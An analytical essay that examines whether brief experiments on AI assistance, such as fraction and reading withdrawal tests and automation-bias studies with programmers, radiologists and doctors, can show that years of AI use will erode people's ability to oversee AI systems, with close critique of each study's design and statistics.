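# What short experiments on AI reliance can show about long-term loss of human oversight

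## The question and the concepts it needs

Human oversight of an AI system means that people watch what the system does, check its output and step in when it goes wrong. Much AI policy depends on it. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and requires the organisations using them to assign oversight to staff with the right competence and training. Gan and Gan (2026) point out in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that the Act does not specify how those staff keep their competence once the AI does the routine work.

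Researchers have begun to test how AI help affects people's own abilities, often in short online experiments. Paid volunteers work through problems with a chatbot. The researchers then take the chatbot away and compare these volunteers with others who never had it. This withdrawal test measures unaided performance, which is how well a person does the task without AI. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), sessions of 10 to 15 minutes were enough for the chatbot group to do worse.

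Suppose a professional software engineer reviews changes to a company's payment system before they go live. For five years an AI agent, a program that carries out many steps on its own, has written most of the code, and her job is to catch its mistakes. One day the agent writes a refund function that sends the money a second time whenever the bank's server is slow to respond. This report examines the inference that if ten minutes of help leaves the volunteers measurably worse at working on their own, years of it will leave her unable to see the bug.

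Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, state without qualification that "oversight degrades the overseer". *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for designing human oversight, makes a more guarded claim, that using AI "may undermine the expertise needed to oversee" it. Liu and colleagues, more cautious still, write that the effects could be profound if they hold over longer periods, but they do not know whether the deficit they measured lasts even a few hours.

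### Seven links

Spelled out, the inference has seven steps.

1. Brief help from an AI lowers a person's unaided performance.
2. The drop lasts beyond the session.
3. It grows with continued use.
4. It occurs in trained professionals.
5. It affects the skill of finding errors, as well as the skill of doing the work.
6. Organisations do not compensate, for example with practice sessions, second reviewers or better tools.
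7. Oversight fails: errors that people would once have caught get through.

Each link needs its own evidence. A withdrawal test at the end of a ten-minute session, taken alone, provides evidence only about the first. A drop in performance could be gone by the next morning. It could also last but stay the same size however long people go on using the AI, which would satisfy the second link and break the third. The fifth link is easy to overlook. Our engineer may well have become slow and clumsy at writing code from scratch while still reading other people's code as well as ever.

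A long chain is also less likely to hold than it seems. If each of seven links has a 90 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the whole chain has about a 48 percent chance (0.9 to the seventh power). The 90 percent figure is only an illustration, and it may be far too high or too low for some links.

Oversight can still fail without the chain. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which an agent asks its user for permission so often that the user stops paying attention to the requests. This could happen to an engineer in her first month, even if she has lost none of her skills.

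### Bainbridge's argument

The worry is much older than chatbots. Bainbridge (1983) described it in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about the operators of industrial plants, with some examples from the flight deck.

Bainbridge's argument starts with a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not automate, and must also monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skills that operators used to maintain by running the plant. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level in a few smooth actions, but without practice, she argued, will start to overshoot and correct as an inexperienced one does. Knowledge fades in a similar way, since people most easily recall what they use often. The operator also has to take over when something is already wrong with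 the plant, which requires more skill than usual.

She added that former manual operators were monitoring the automated plants of her day, which were "riding on their skills", but that these operators' successors would never have run a plant by hand.

Part of the argument applies even to people who have kept their skills. If a company installs a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, no person can check its decisions as it makes them. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". A reviewer faces much the same problem when an agent writes code faster than anyone can read it.

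Bainbridge thought the decline was avoidable. She suggested that operators take hands-on control for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator where that was impractical. She also noted that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely intervene. The sixth link, what organisations do about the problem, was therefore part of the discussion from the start.

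The paper argues from general facts about skill and memory, with a handful of studies in support. It gives no rate of decline and no figure for how much practice is enough. The analogy to code review is also imperfect. Bainbridge's operator might go for long stretches without touching the controls, whereas a code reviewer reads code all day, which is a large part of the skill in question, so reviewing may keep the reviewer in practice.

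*Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* (Macnamara, Berber and colleagues, 2024) offers a reply to that objection, though its own examples are radiologists and surgeons. People can keep doing a task but stop doing some of the thinking it requires. The engineer still approves twenty changes a day, but an AI tool now summarises each one and marks the suspicious lines, and she no longer works out for herself what happens when a server is slow. Earlier research found that skills decay faster when they depend more on thinking than on movement. Macnamara and colleagues infer that AI, which takes over the thinking, will probably erode skill more than older automation did.

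They also propose that the people affected may not notice. Unlike a surgeon who knows she has not operated for three years, one who operates every week with AI guidance and gets good results has no obvious reason to doubt her own ability. Learners may similarly mistake the ease of an assisted task for understanding.

This was a theoretical proposal without new data, and its authors wrote that they knew of no research on how AI assistants affect their users' skill. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) has since reported a logic-puzzle experiment in which forecasts based on how well people did with AI help overestimated how well they later did alone. This supports half of the idea, that a manager cannot judge an employee's skill from her assisted output. However, the researchers made the forecasts, so the experiment does not show whether the participants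 misjudged their own skill.

### Five ways to miss the same bug

Suppose the engineer approves the double refund. An observer would see only that a reviewer who has worked with AI missed a bug. At least five things could explain the miss, and they differ in how long they last and what would fix them.

She may have lost a skill she once had. Five years ago she asked of every payment function what would happen if the reply came late, and she no longer does. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) defines this loss, called deskilling, as "regression through disuse". Showing it requires a record of what she could do before, because a low score today could also mean that she was never much good. Developers do worry about deskilling. In the survey reported in *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64.2 percent of respondents named skill degradation as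 a challenge of AI tools, and 89.8 percent said that they always or often verify AI-generated code. Both figures are self-reported, and neither measures how many bugs anyone finds.

A younger colleague might miss the same bug because the AI has handled slow servers since his first day, so he never learned to look for it. This is failure to acquire a skill, which medical writers call "never-skilling". Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied it in 52 developers, who had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a programming library. The library was new to all of them, so they had no skill with it to lose. Those with an AI assistant scored lower on a quiz afterwards, which covered debugging, code reading and concepts. Shen and Tamkin consider all three necessary for checking AI-written code. Experience protects only partly against never-skilling, because even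 an experienced engineer is a beginner in a programming language she has just taken up. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* makes a similar point about doctors, whose expertise is uneven, so an experienced doctor can meet a case for which she has no template.

Her skill may instead be intact, and she may have followed the machine. The AI tool commented on three lines, none of them in the refund function, so she examined those three and approved the change. This is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice or to miss what it fails to flag. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports on 29 developers who carried out 72 reviews, some by hand and some starting from a review by a version of ChatGPT now several generations old. Developers who started from the AI's review concentrated on the places it had flagged. They reported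 more minor problems than those working by hand, but did not report a larger number of serious ones.

Macnamara and colleagues distinguish automation bias from skill loss because the bias ends when the automation is removed, while the skill loss remains. Short experiments that test people after removing the automation therefore cannot detect automation bias, because there is no machine left to follow, although in most real oversight the machine is still running.

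A fourth possibility is that she did not know what was going on. The agent had changed forty files overnight, and she was unaware that an earlier change had switched on automatic retries. If she had known, she would have seen the double refund at once. Human-factors researchers call this a loss of situation awareness. Endsley's 1995 definition, which *‘Situation awareness’ in midwifery practice* quotes, covers perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. Bainbridge treated it separately from long-term knowledge, noting that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. People need time and information to regain situation awareness, and practice does little to restore it.

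Finally, she may have been able to find the bug but not tried very hard. Lower effort may also explain part of the laboratory results, since Liu and colleagues gave their volunteers a skip button and no penalty for using it. It is less clear whether professionals slacken in the same way. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners during code review. The practitioners looked longer at passages labelled as AI-written, up to 60 percent longer for the more complex code, and scanned them about as thoroughly as the rest. Humans had written all of the code, so the difference came from the label. The researchers planted faults in the code but did not score whether anyone found them.

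These explanations can overlap. A reviewer who defers to the tool for long enough also stops practising, so automation bias may lead to deskilling. But the inference predicts deskilling specifically for the engineer, and a ten-minute experiment is poorly suited to detecting it, because ten minutes is too short for an adult to forget how to subtract fractions.

### Terms for reading the studies

A company might want to know how five years of AI help will affect its 40 code reviewers. A researcher who can't wait that long recruits 300 volunteers online and gives them puzzles for 15 minutes. This is an analog study, which uses convenient people, tasks or settings in place of the ones the researcher wants to understand.

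Suppose the volunteers who had AI help later solve 60 percent of the puzzles alone, while the others solve 70 percent. If the researcher ran the experiment well, the ten-point gap is real for those people and those puzzles. External validity is the extent to which it also holds for other people, tasks, outcomes, settings and times. The company's 40 reviewers might show a gap of one point or thirty, which would make the original result a bad guide to the reviewers even though it was correct.

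Cohen's d lets researchers compare gaps measured on different scales. It is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. According to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, the AI group in Shen and Tamkin's experiment averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the other group averaged 67 percent. The d was 0.738, which implies a standard deviation of about 23 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the AI group did worse than roughly 77 percent of the other group. If individual scores had varied twice as much, the same 17-point gap would have given a d of 0.37, so a large d can come from a large gap or from individual scores that are close together.

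For outcomes that either happen or do not, such as catching a bug, researchers often report an odds ratio. If reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted bugs before their company adopts AI and 60 of 100 afterwards, the odds of a catch fall from 80:20, which is 4, to 60:40, which is 1.5. Dividing the second by the first gives an odds ratio of 0.375, where 1 would mean no change. The share of bugs caught has fallen by a quarter, but a reader could easily mistake the odds ratio for a fall of more than 60 percent. The rarer the outcome, the closer the odds ratio is to the plain ratio of the two rates. For the Polish colonoscopy study, *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) gives detection rates without AI of 28.4 percent before AI was introduced and 22.4 percent after, so the unadjusted odds ratio is about 0.73 and the plain ratio 0.79.

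## Short experiments that give AI help and then remove it

Liu and colleagues ran three withdrawal tests on a total of 1,222 people, compared with 52 in Shen and Tamkin's programming experiment. They recruited everyone through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. In the first test, 354 Americans received $2.60 each for about 13 minutes of fraction problems. Their pay didn't depend on how many problems they solved, wrong answers carried no penalty, and they could skip any problem by pressing a button.

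The researchers randomly assigned 191 participants to the AI group and the other 163 to a control group. For the first 12 of the 15 problems, the AI group had GPT-5 in a panel beside the question. The researchers had already given it the problem and the solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The instructions had said that the AI would be unavailable for some problems, but the panel disappeared without warning before the last three, which were the test. The control group did all 15 problems alone. Participants in both groups saw the correct solution whenever they got a problem wrong.

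The AI group solved 57 percent of the test problems, compared with 73 percent for the control group. The AI group also skipped more problems, 20 percent compared with 11 percent. Liu and colleagues use skipping to measure persistence, because wrong guesses carried no penalty and anyone who skipped a problem had decided not to try.

The researchers repeated the experiment on 667 new people with several changes to the design, then ran a version that tested reading comprehension. In the reading version, 201 people answered five multiple-choice questions about pairs of short texts, with or without AI, and then three more without it. The questions came from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance exam.

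| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: controls | Cohen's d for solving | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fraction experiment | 307 | 57% | 73% | −0.42 (−0.66 to −0.19) | 20% | 11% |
| Second fraction experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | −0.19 (−0.36 to −0.03) | 10% | 7% |
| Reading experiment | 168 | 76% | 89% | −0.42 (−0.73 to −0.11) | 8% | 1% |

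The range after each d is its 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the set of true effects that would fit the data.

The AI group solved fewer problems in all three experiments, and chance is a poor explanation for that. The evidence on persistence is less consistent. In the second fraction experiment, the largest of the three, the difference in skipping was not statistically significant. If AI had no effect on skipping, a difference at least that large would occur about one time in four.

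Giving up also can't explain the whole gap in solving. Even if people in the AI group would otherwise have solved every extra problem they skipped, skipping would account for only about half of the gap in each experiment (9 points of 16, 3 of 6, and 7 of 13). The rest comes from wrong answers, though some of those may have been guesses.

### Who was left in the comparison

In the first fraction experiment, Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, in order to keep only people who could do basic fractions. But the AI group had an assistant that solved the practice problems for them, so someone who couldn't add fractions would pass in the AI group and fail in the control group. The rule removed 6 of the 191 people in the AI group (about 3 percent) and 41 of the 163 controls (about 25 percent).

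Random assignment makes two groups comparable at the start, but they are no longer comparable after the weakest quarter of one is removed. As a rough estimate, if a quarter of the AI group would also have failed without the AI, about 42 of the 185 people who stayed in it should have been removed too. In the extreme case where those 42 solved none of the test problems, the other 143 averaged 74 percent and the gap between the groups disappears. If the 42 solved 30 percent, the others averaged 65 percent and a gap of about 8 points remains.

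Liu and colleagues designed the second fraction experiment to fix this problem. Everyone took a pretest of three easy problems before the AI was available, and the researchers excluded only people who solved none of them or failed the attention check. This time they lost similar shares of each group, 11.7 percent with AI and 12.9 percent without. The gap in solve rates fell from 16 points to 6, and the effect size (d) fell by more than half.

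The fairer exclusions are probably the main reason, but other things changed too, such as the pretest, which gave the AI group a little practice of their own. The confidence intervals of the two experiments also overlap. Still, 0.19 is the estimate to use for fractions. That is a small effect by the usual convention, and the data are compatible with one close to zero.

The second fraction experiment also introduced a new difference between the groups. Its instructions "highly encourage" the controls to use pen and paper and to take their time, but encourage the AI group only to use the AI. Writing out the steps makes a three-step fraction problem easier, so this advice could have given the controls an advantage even if the AI had no effect on anyone's ability. In the reading experiment, too, the researchers urged only the controls to take their time.

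### Missed practice

Even if the comparison were perfectly fair, a gap in test scores would not by itself show that using AI made people worse at fractions. By the time of the test in the second fraction experiment, the controls had worked through 11 practice problems by hand and had seen the solution whenever they made a mistake, while most of the AI group had not. Liu and colleagues chose fractions partly because people get better at them with practice. So the controls may have improved while the AI group stayed the same, which would produce the same gap as the AI group getting worse.

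The difference matters a lot for the engineer who reviews payment code. If ten minutes with an AI takes away some of an ability people already had, then five years might take away much of hers. If the AI group merely missed a warm-up, the experiment shows little about her case, because she learned to read payment code long before she had the agent. Whether she loses that skill through years of disuse is a separate question.

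Several details of the test favour missed practice as an explanation. One of its three problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, is also a practice problem in both fraction experiments. Participants in the control group had worked it out a few minutes earlier, or had seen the solution after getting it wrong. Someone in the AI group may have copied 11/20 from the panel without thinking. Another test problem uses the same sum, 2/3 + 1/4, as one of its steps.

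Liu and colleagues report one apparent decline in ability, though harder test problems could explain it. In the second fraction experiment, people who said they had used the AI mainly to get answers scored 10 points lower on the test than on their own pretest. The pretest consisted of one-step problems such as 2/3 × 1/2, while two of the three test problems took two or three steps, so someone whose ability had not changed should score lower on the test. The controls scored one point higher despite the harder problems, which suggests that practice had helped them.

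A third group would help to separate the two explanations. Its members would take the pretest, watch a video for ten minutes and then take the test. If they scored about the same as the AI group, the AI users had only missed out on practice. If they scored higher, using the AI had done some harm beyond the missed practice.

Wu and colleagues did not include such a group either, but their logic-puzzle experiment comes closer to an answer because they tested people on the same kind of puzzle before and after the AI was available. In each puzzle, participants had to put six objects in the correct order. The researchers recruited people on Prolific, paid them a bonus for every puzzle solved, and charged them for help. Each request to a simulated AI revealed the place of one object and cost the equivalent of 1.5 or 2.7 cents. The researchers analysed data from 124 people, 82 of whom had access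 to the help for 20 minutes.

All three groups improved. The number of objects placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 in the group without AI, 1.66 in the group with more expensive help and 1.32 in the group with cheaper help. At the end the three groups were equally accurate, but the cheaper-help group took 112 seconds per puzzle, against 92 for the group without AI. This pattern fits missed practice, since people with cheaper help learned less on average but still finished better than they started. The evidence is thin, though, because the difference in improvement between the cheaper-help group and the group without AI passes only a lenient statistical test.

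Missed practice is a less convincing explanation for the reading experiment. Five short passages teach an adult very little about reading, although they may teach the question format, which barely varies. Reduced effort seems more likely. The AI group skipped 8 percent of the test questions, while the controls skipped almost none. Liu and colleagues counted any answer given within five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the texts in that time. With flat pay, a person who has just watched an AI answer five questions has little reason to read two dense paragraphs. A reviewer who will have to explain a double refund to her manager has more reason to make an effort.

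Participants may also have been annoyed at losing the AI. flyingpenguin's *Skinner's AI*, a combative blog post, interprets the result as a withdrawal effect, meaning the behaviour of someone whose reward has just stopped. In the two later experiments, Liu and colleagues tried to balance this by also giving the controls a panel, with worked examples or reading tips, and removing it before the test. But losing examples or tips is hardly the same as losing something that does the work for you. If irritation is part of the effect, it might wear off after ten problems or by the next day, and a three-problem test can't show whether it does.

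### People who chose not to use the AI

At the end of the second fraction experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the 308 people in the AI group how they had used the assistant. Sixty-one percent said they had used it mainly for answers, 27 percent said for hints or clarifications, and 12 percent said they had not used it. Those who mainly sought answers solved 65 percent of the test problems, compared with 76 percent for those who sought hints or clarifications and 89 percent for those who said they had not used the assistant. These differences alone don't show that asking for answers harms performance or that asking for hints is harmless, because people chose how to use the assistant.

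The non-users' results are a reason to doubt this. These 37 people ignored the AI and did the practice problems themselves, as the controls did, yet they scored 12 points higher than the controls. The AI can't have taught them anything, so it's more likely that people who turn down AI answers when their pay is fixed are more diligent than average or more interested in fractions. The answer-seekers scored 12 points below the controls, and similar self-selection could explain some or all of that gap too.

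Liu and colleagues point out that the groups had similar pretest scores and that these comparisons are not necessarily causal. Three easy problems are a coarse measure of ability, and an even weaker measure of whether someone will bother with a hard problem later.

The full experiment avoids this problem because participants were randomly assigned to be offered the AI or not. The 6-point gap comes from comparing everyone who was offered it with everyone who was not. Any advice about how to use AI safely has to rest on weaker evidence than this comparison.

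Wu and colleagues had the same limitation. In their data, the number of times people asked for help did not predict how much they improved, but the share of time they spent working before asking weakly did. However, the researchers could randomise only the price of help, and participants chose how long to work before asking.

### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin's experiment used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which was new to all the participants. Half of them had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, in a chat window while they worked on the tasks. Since nobody knew the library beforehand, the 17-point gap on the quiz must be a gap in learning. Everyone received a flat $150 and was told to finish as fast as possible, which may have pushed people towards letting the AI write the code.

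The programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to work out what had gone wrong, which is probably why they learned more. The gap between the groups was widest on the debugging questions and narrowest on code reading, which both groups had done during the tasks. Debugging is closer to the engineer's job than anything in the fraction experiments. However, Shen and Tamkin had not planned the breakdown by question type in advance, and each group had 26 people, so the pattern needs checking on a new sample.

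They also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI group by how people had used the assistant. Twelve people relied on it to write or debug their code, and averaged about 33 percent on the quiz. Another 12 asked it to explain its code or asked it only conceptual questions, and averaged about 69 percent, slightly above the programmers who had no AI. The pattern with the highest average, 86 percent, included only two people. People also chose how to use the assistant, as the answer-seekers and hint-seekers did in the fractions experiment, so these differences don't show that the way they used it caused their scores.

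Effect estimates from small samples also tend to be too large. In a pilot with 20 people, Shen and Tamkin measured a d of 1.7 on the quiz. They planned the main experiment assuming that the true effect was about half that, and measured a slightly smaller d of 0.74.

Shen and Tamkin's experiment supports the worry about never-skilling. It does not show that AI makes you slower and dumber, although Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation*, remarked two days after the paper's release that people were treating it as proof of that. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be chance, and learning less about one library in one sitting is far from becoming dumber. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from working with AI agents, which do not require their users to think up a question.

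### Students who learned more with AI

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite effect. They brought 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College, in the United States, into supervised computer rooms. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay on it. The researchers randomly chose which students could use AI. All the students then took a short test without it. About a week later, they came back for a longer test and a second essay, again without AI.

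On the first test, the students without AI got 56.3 percent of the questions right, and those allowed to use AI did 6.7 points better. A week later, the students without AI got 49.5 percent, and the others were still 5.1 points ahead. Both gaps equal 0.27 standard deviations, which is bigger than the loss in the second fraction experiment. Liu and colleagues and Shen and Tamkin did not include a delayed test.

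The most likely reason AI helped in the student experiment but hurt in the fraction experiments is that it replaced different work. In the fraction experiments, it did what participants later had to do themselves on the test. In the student experiment, it did some of the writing, while the tests covered facts and concepts. Students with AI spent a smaller share of their time drafting and organising text and a larger share reading and searching, and they most often asked it for explanations.

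The incentives differed too. Contractor and Reyes rewarded correct answers with lottery tickets, each with a chance of winning $100, and the students knew from the start that they would have to show what they had learned. Liu's participants had no stake in the three final problems.

Based on chat logs, Contractor and Reyes classed 32 percent of the AI users as having had the AI do the work for them. In the first session, these students' essays were about half a standard deviation better than those of students without AI. A week later, when they wrote alone, the advantage had disappeared, but they did no worse than the students who never had AI, on either the essay or the test. The comparison shows no sign of a lasting loss, though it is weaker because the students chose how to use the AI.

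The students with AI also estimated its benefit fairly accurately, guessing that it had raised their own scores by 3.8 points on average. This is weak evidence against Macnamara and colleagues' suggestion that learners will mistake the ease of an assisted task for understanding.

The immediate gain may be smaller than it appears, because students who had been allowed AI were more likely to cheat on the first test. Among the other students, 4.9 percent cheated, by their own account or a supervisor's, and the rate was 12.6 percentage points higher among those who had been allowed AI. Contractor and Reyes calculate that this could explain up to about a third of the gain. They also warn against concluding that AI will raise learning in general, because their sessions kept everyone at the task for about the same time, whereas many students at home use AI to finish early.

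The result is not an outlier, though. Contractor and Reyes compared it with 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments, and the average effect on later unaided performance was a gain of 0.18 standard deviations. The losses often came from settings where the AI could do the practice for the learner, and the gains from those where it acted as a coach. Many of those experiments used specially built tutors, which few professionals have. Still, the first step in the inference about oversight, that brief help from an AI lowers a person's unaided performance, holds only for some tasks and some kinds of help.

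### Secret AI use by participants

All of these comparisons depend on the control group working without AI. Researchers can check this in a supervised room, but in online studies they mostly have to trust participants, who could open a chatbot in another browser tab.

In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35 percent of the participants assigned to work without AI used it anyway, on the coding tasks or the quiz. The researchers gave stricter warnings in a second pilot, and about 25 percent still did. They then moved to another recruitment platform where they could record participants' screens, and used the recordings from a later pilot to confirm that its control group had not used AI.

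Hidden AI use in the control group can make the gap between the two groups' test scores look smaller or larger than it is. Participants who secretly use a chatbot during practice but not on the test miss the practice too, so they score like the AI group and the gap shrinks. If they also use it on the test, their scores are inflated and the gap grows.

The size of the second effect depends on how many controls secretly use a chatbot. Imagine that AI doesn't change anyone's ability and that everyone can solve 71 percent of the test problems alone. If one control in five uses a chatbot throughout and solves everything, the controls will average 77 percent. The two scores in the second fraction experiment were also 71 and 77 percent. If only one control in twenty does this, the false gap is about 1.5 points.

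This requires the AI group to cheat less on the test than the controls do. They might, because a control who cheats will probably have had a chatbot open since the early problems, whereas people in the AI group had no need for their own until the panel disappeared with three problems left. But people who have just got used to an AI might instead be quicker to open another one, in which case the true effect would be larger than the measured one.

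Liu and colleagues asked participants not to use AI tools or Google. In the first fraction experiment, they did not mention calculators, some of which can handle fractions. In the second, they asked participants not to use calculators either.

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) has the best evidence on how common secret AI use is on Prolific, because it does not rely on people's own accounts. The researchers obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and matched them by time to 712,930 submissions the workers had made to studies. ChatGPT had contributed to 1 percent of the submissions. Although 68 percent of the workers had used it for at least one submission, 5 percent of the workers accounted for almost two thirds of the cases.

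In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) used keystrokes and pasted text to detect AI-written answers in a survey about drones and privacy. They estimated that under 10 percent of respondents on Prolific had used AI, compared with more than 80 percent on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an older platform. When they asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, they detected no AI use. This result is mildly reassuring about the fraction experiments, whose participants received a similar request.

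Other figures are higher. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that nearly a third of about 800 Prolific users told researchers they had used AI for some of their survey work. But having ever used AI is a much looser standard than having used it in a particular study. It also covers very different uses. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes a range from translating the instructions to handing the whole study over to an AI agent.

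The 1 percent figure also has limits. Sehgal and colleagues saw only ChatGPT use, and three quarters of their workers also used another AI service more than once a month. The figure is an average over every kind of study, and people may be more tempted to use AI on a maths problem with one right answer than on a question about their opinions. They also have little to deter them. In the 60 cases where the researchers could see that a study had banned AI and knew whether the worker was paid, every worker was paid.

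This evidence suggests that fewer than one in five control participants on Prolific cheat by using AI, and hidden AI use is unlikely to explain the whole gap in Liu's experiments. But it could easily explain a point or two, which is a good part of a 6-point gap. Sehgal and colleagues cite two simulations from other studies. Hidden AI use made a true effect look smaller in one and made a result look larger in the other, so researchers can't just apply a standard correction.

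Supervision reduces the problem but doesn't quite eliminate it. Contractor and Reyes had two people watching each room, but detection software still flagged 12.8 percent of the text in essays by students assigned to write without AI. They attributed this to a mixture of actual AI use, false alarms and students who write like a chatbot.

### From ten minutes to years

Liu and colleagues discuss what their results could mean over periods much longer than ten minutes. They write that if such effects build up over months and years, we may create "a generation of learners" who are no longer willing to struggle with a problem unaided. Later in the paper they use a weaker condition, writing that if sustained use erodes motivation and persistence, the effects "will accumulate over years" and will be hard to reverse by the time anyone sees them.

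They propose two ways this could happen. An AI that finishes tasks in seconds may change people's sense of how long a task should take, so that working alone feels like more effort and they use the AI again. And people who never work alone may never find out what they can do. Both ideas are plausible, and the first would reinforce itself. But the experiments measured answers and skips in a single session per person, and did not compare smaller and larger amounts of AI help.

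In a July 2026 survey of 2,500 Prolific workers, Sehgal and colleagues found that about 63 percent used ChatGPT at least once a week. The controls in Liu's experiments came from the same platform, so many of them had probably been using AI for months or years. If each ten-minute session permanently lowered a person's score by 6 percentage points, someone who started at 77 percent would reach zero after 13 sessions. The controls still solved 77 percent, which suggests that sessions don't each cause a permanent loss of that size.

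The 6-point loss must therefore fade between sessions, level off quickly, or apply only to the kind of problem the person has just handed over to the AI. Irritation at losing the AI would fit a loss that fades, and missed practice would fit one limited to that kind of problem. A slow decline is still possible. Ten minutes of AI use could cause a temporary drop of 6 points and a permanent drop of a hundredth of a point, and over five years of daily use the permanent drops would add up to about 18 points. A test of three fraction problems at the end of one session could not detect a permanent drop that small.

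## Short experiments on catching an AI's mistakes

In a second kind of short experiment, researchers leave the AI in place, make sure some of its advice is wrong, and count how often people notice. This is closer to oversight than a withdrawal test, which takes the AI away, because participants do roughly the same job as the engineer, who has to catch the agent's mistakes while it is still working. It can't detect deskilling, though, because someone who follows a wrong suggestion during a half-hour session may still have all her skill.

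Much of this research is on doctors, so it avoids one weakness of the fraction experiments, whose participants were whoever signed up on Prolific.

### Radiologists and wrong ratings

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) and rate each one on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting a rating each time, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

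Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3 to 24.8 percent among moderately experienced radiologists, and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among the very experienced, who according to Inside Precision Medicine averaged more than 15 years in the job.

These falls are huge, but they compare accuracy with wrong suggestions to accuracy with correct ones. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so nobody knows how the same radiologists would have done alone. Suppose an inexperienced radiologist gets 65 percent right alone, 80 percent with correct suggestions and 20 percent with wrong ones. The fall from 80 to 20 is 60 points, but wrong suggestions lowered her accuracy by only 45. The other 15 are what she gained from correct suggestions. Sánchez adds that no patient's care depended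 on the readings, which may have made the radiologists less careful than they are at work.

### Doctors and chatbots

Wrong advice from a chatbot has a similar effect on doctors, even those who have learned to expect it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on language models, which covered how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases.

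The doctors with the altered advice scored an average of 73.3 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the other doctors. Their first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the others.

The averages appear to cover all six cases, including the three with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those three, the gap on the other three was about 23 points, twice the overall gap. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on doctors who read the wrong advice was probably even larger. As in the mammography experiment, the comparison group had correct AI advice, so part of the gap comes from the help that advice gave them. The trial also cannot show whether the course helped, because every participant took it.

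People may miss some of an AI's mistakes for much the same reason that a junior doctor follows a confident but mistaken consultant. Sánchez describes an experiment in which researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice harmed the doctors' accuracy to a similar extent whichever source it was attributed to.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4's own errors instead of planted ones, because the model, old by then, made enough of them. The researchers gave 101 American radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, 20 cases from a picture quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. One group worked without AI. The other groups saw GPT-4's diagnosis on its own, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or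 a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw a single diagnosis gave the same wrong answer 25 to 31 percent of the time, depending on whether the accompanying text was also wrong. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning did so 30 percent of the time. Those who saw the ranked list gave GPT-4's wrong first choice as their answer 63 to 80 percent of the time.

The list format may not fully explain this result. GPT-4's first choice was wrong in 7 of the 20 cases in that format but in only 4 or 5 in the other two, so the groups faced different sets of errors. The figures also include radiologists who would have made the same mistake unaided. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee doctors, has the same problem because it counted an answer as automation bias whenever it matched the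 AI's wrong suggestion.

Although they followed some of the AI's errors, the radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning did better overall than those without AI, by 12.2 percentage points. The other two formats made no significant difference. A hospital deciding whether to buy such a system should care most about overall performance. For oversight, the share of the AI's errors that people catch also matters, and it can be low even when overall performance improves.

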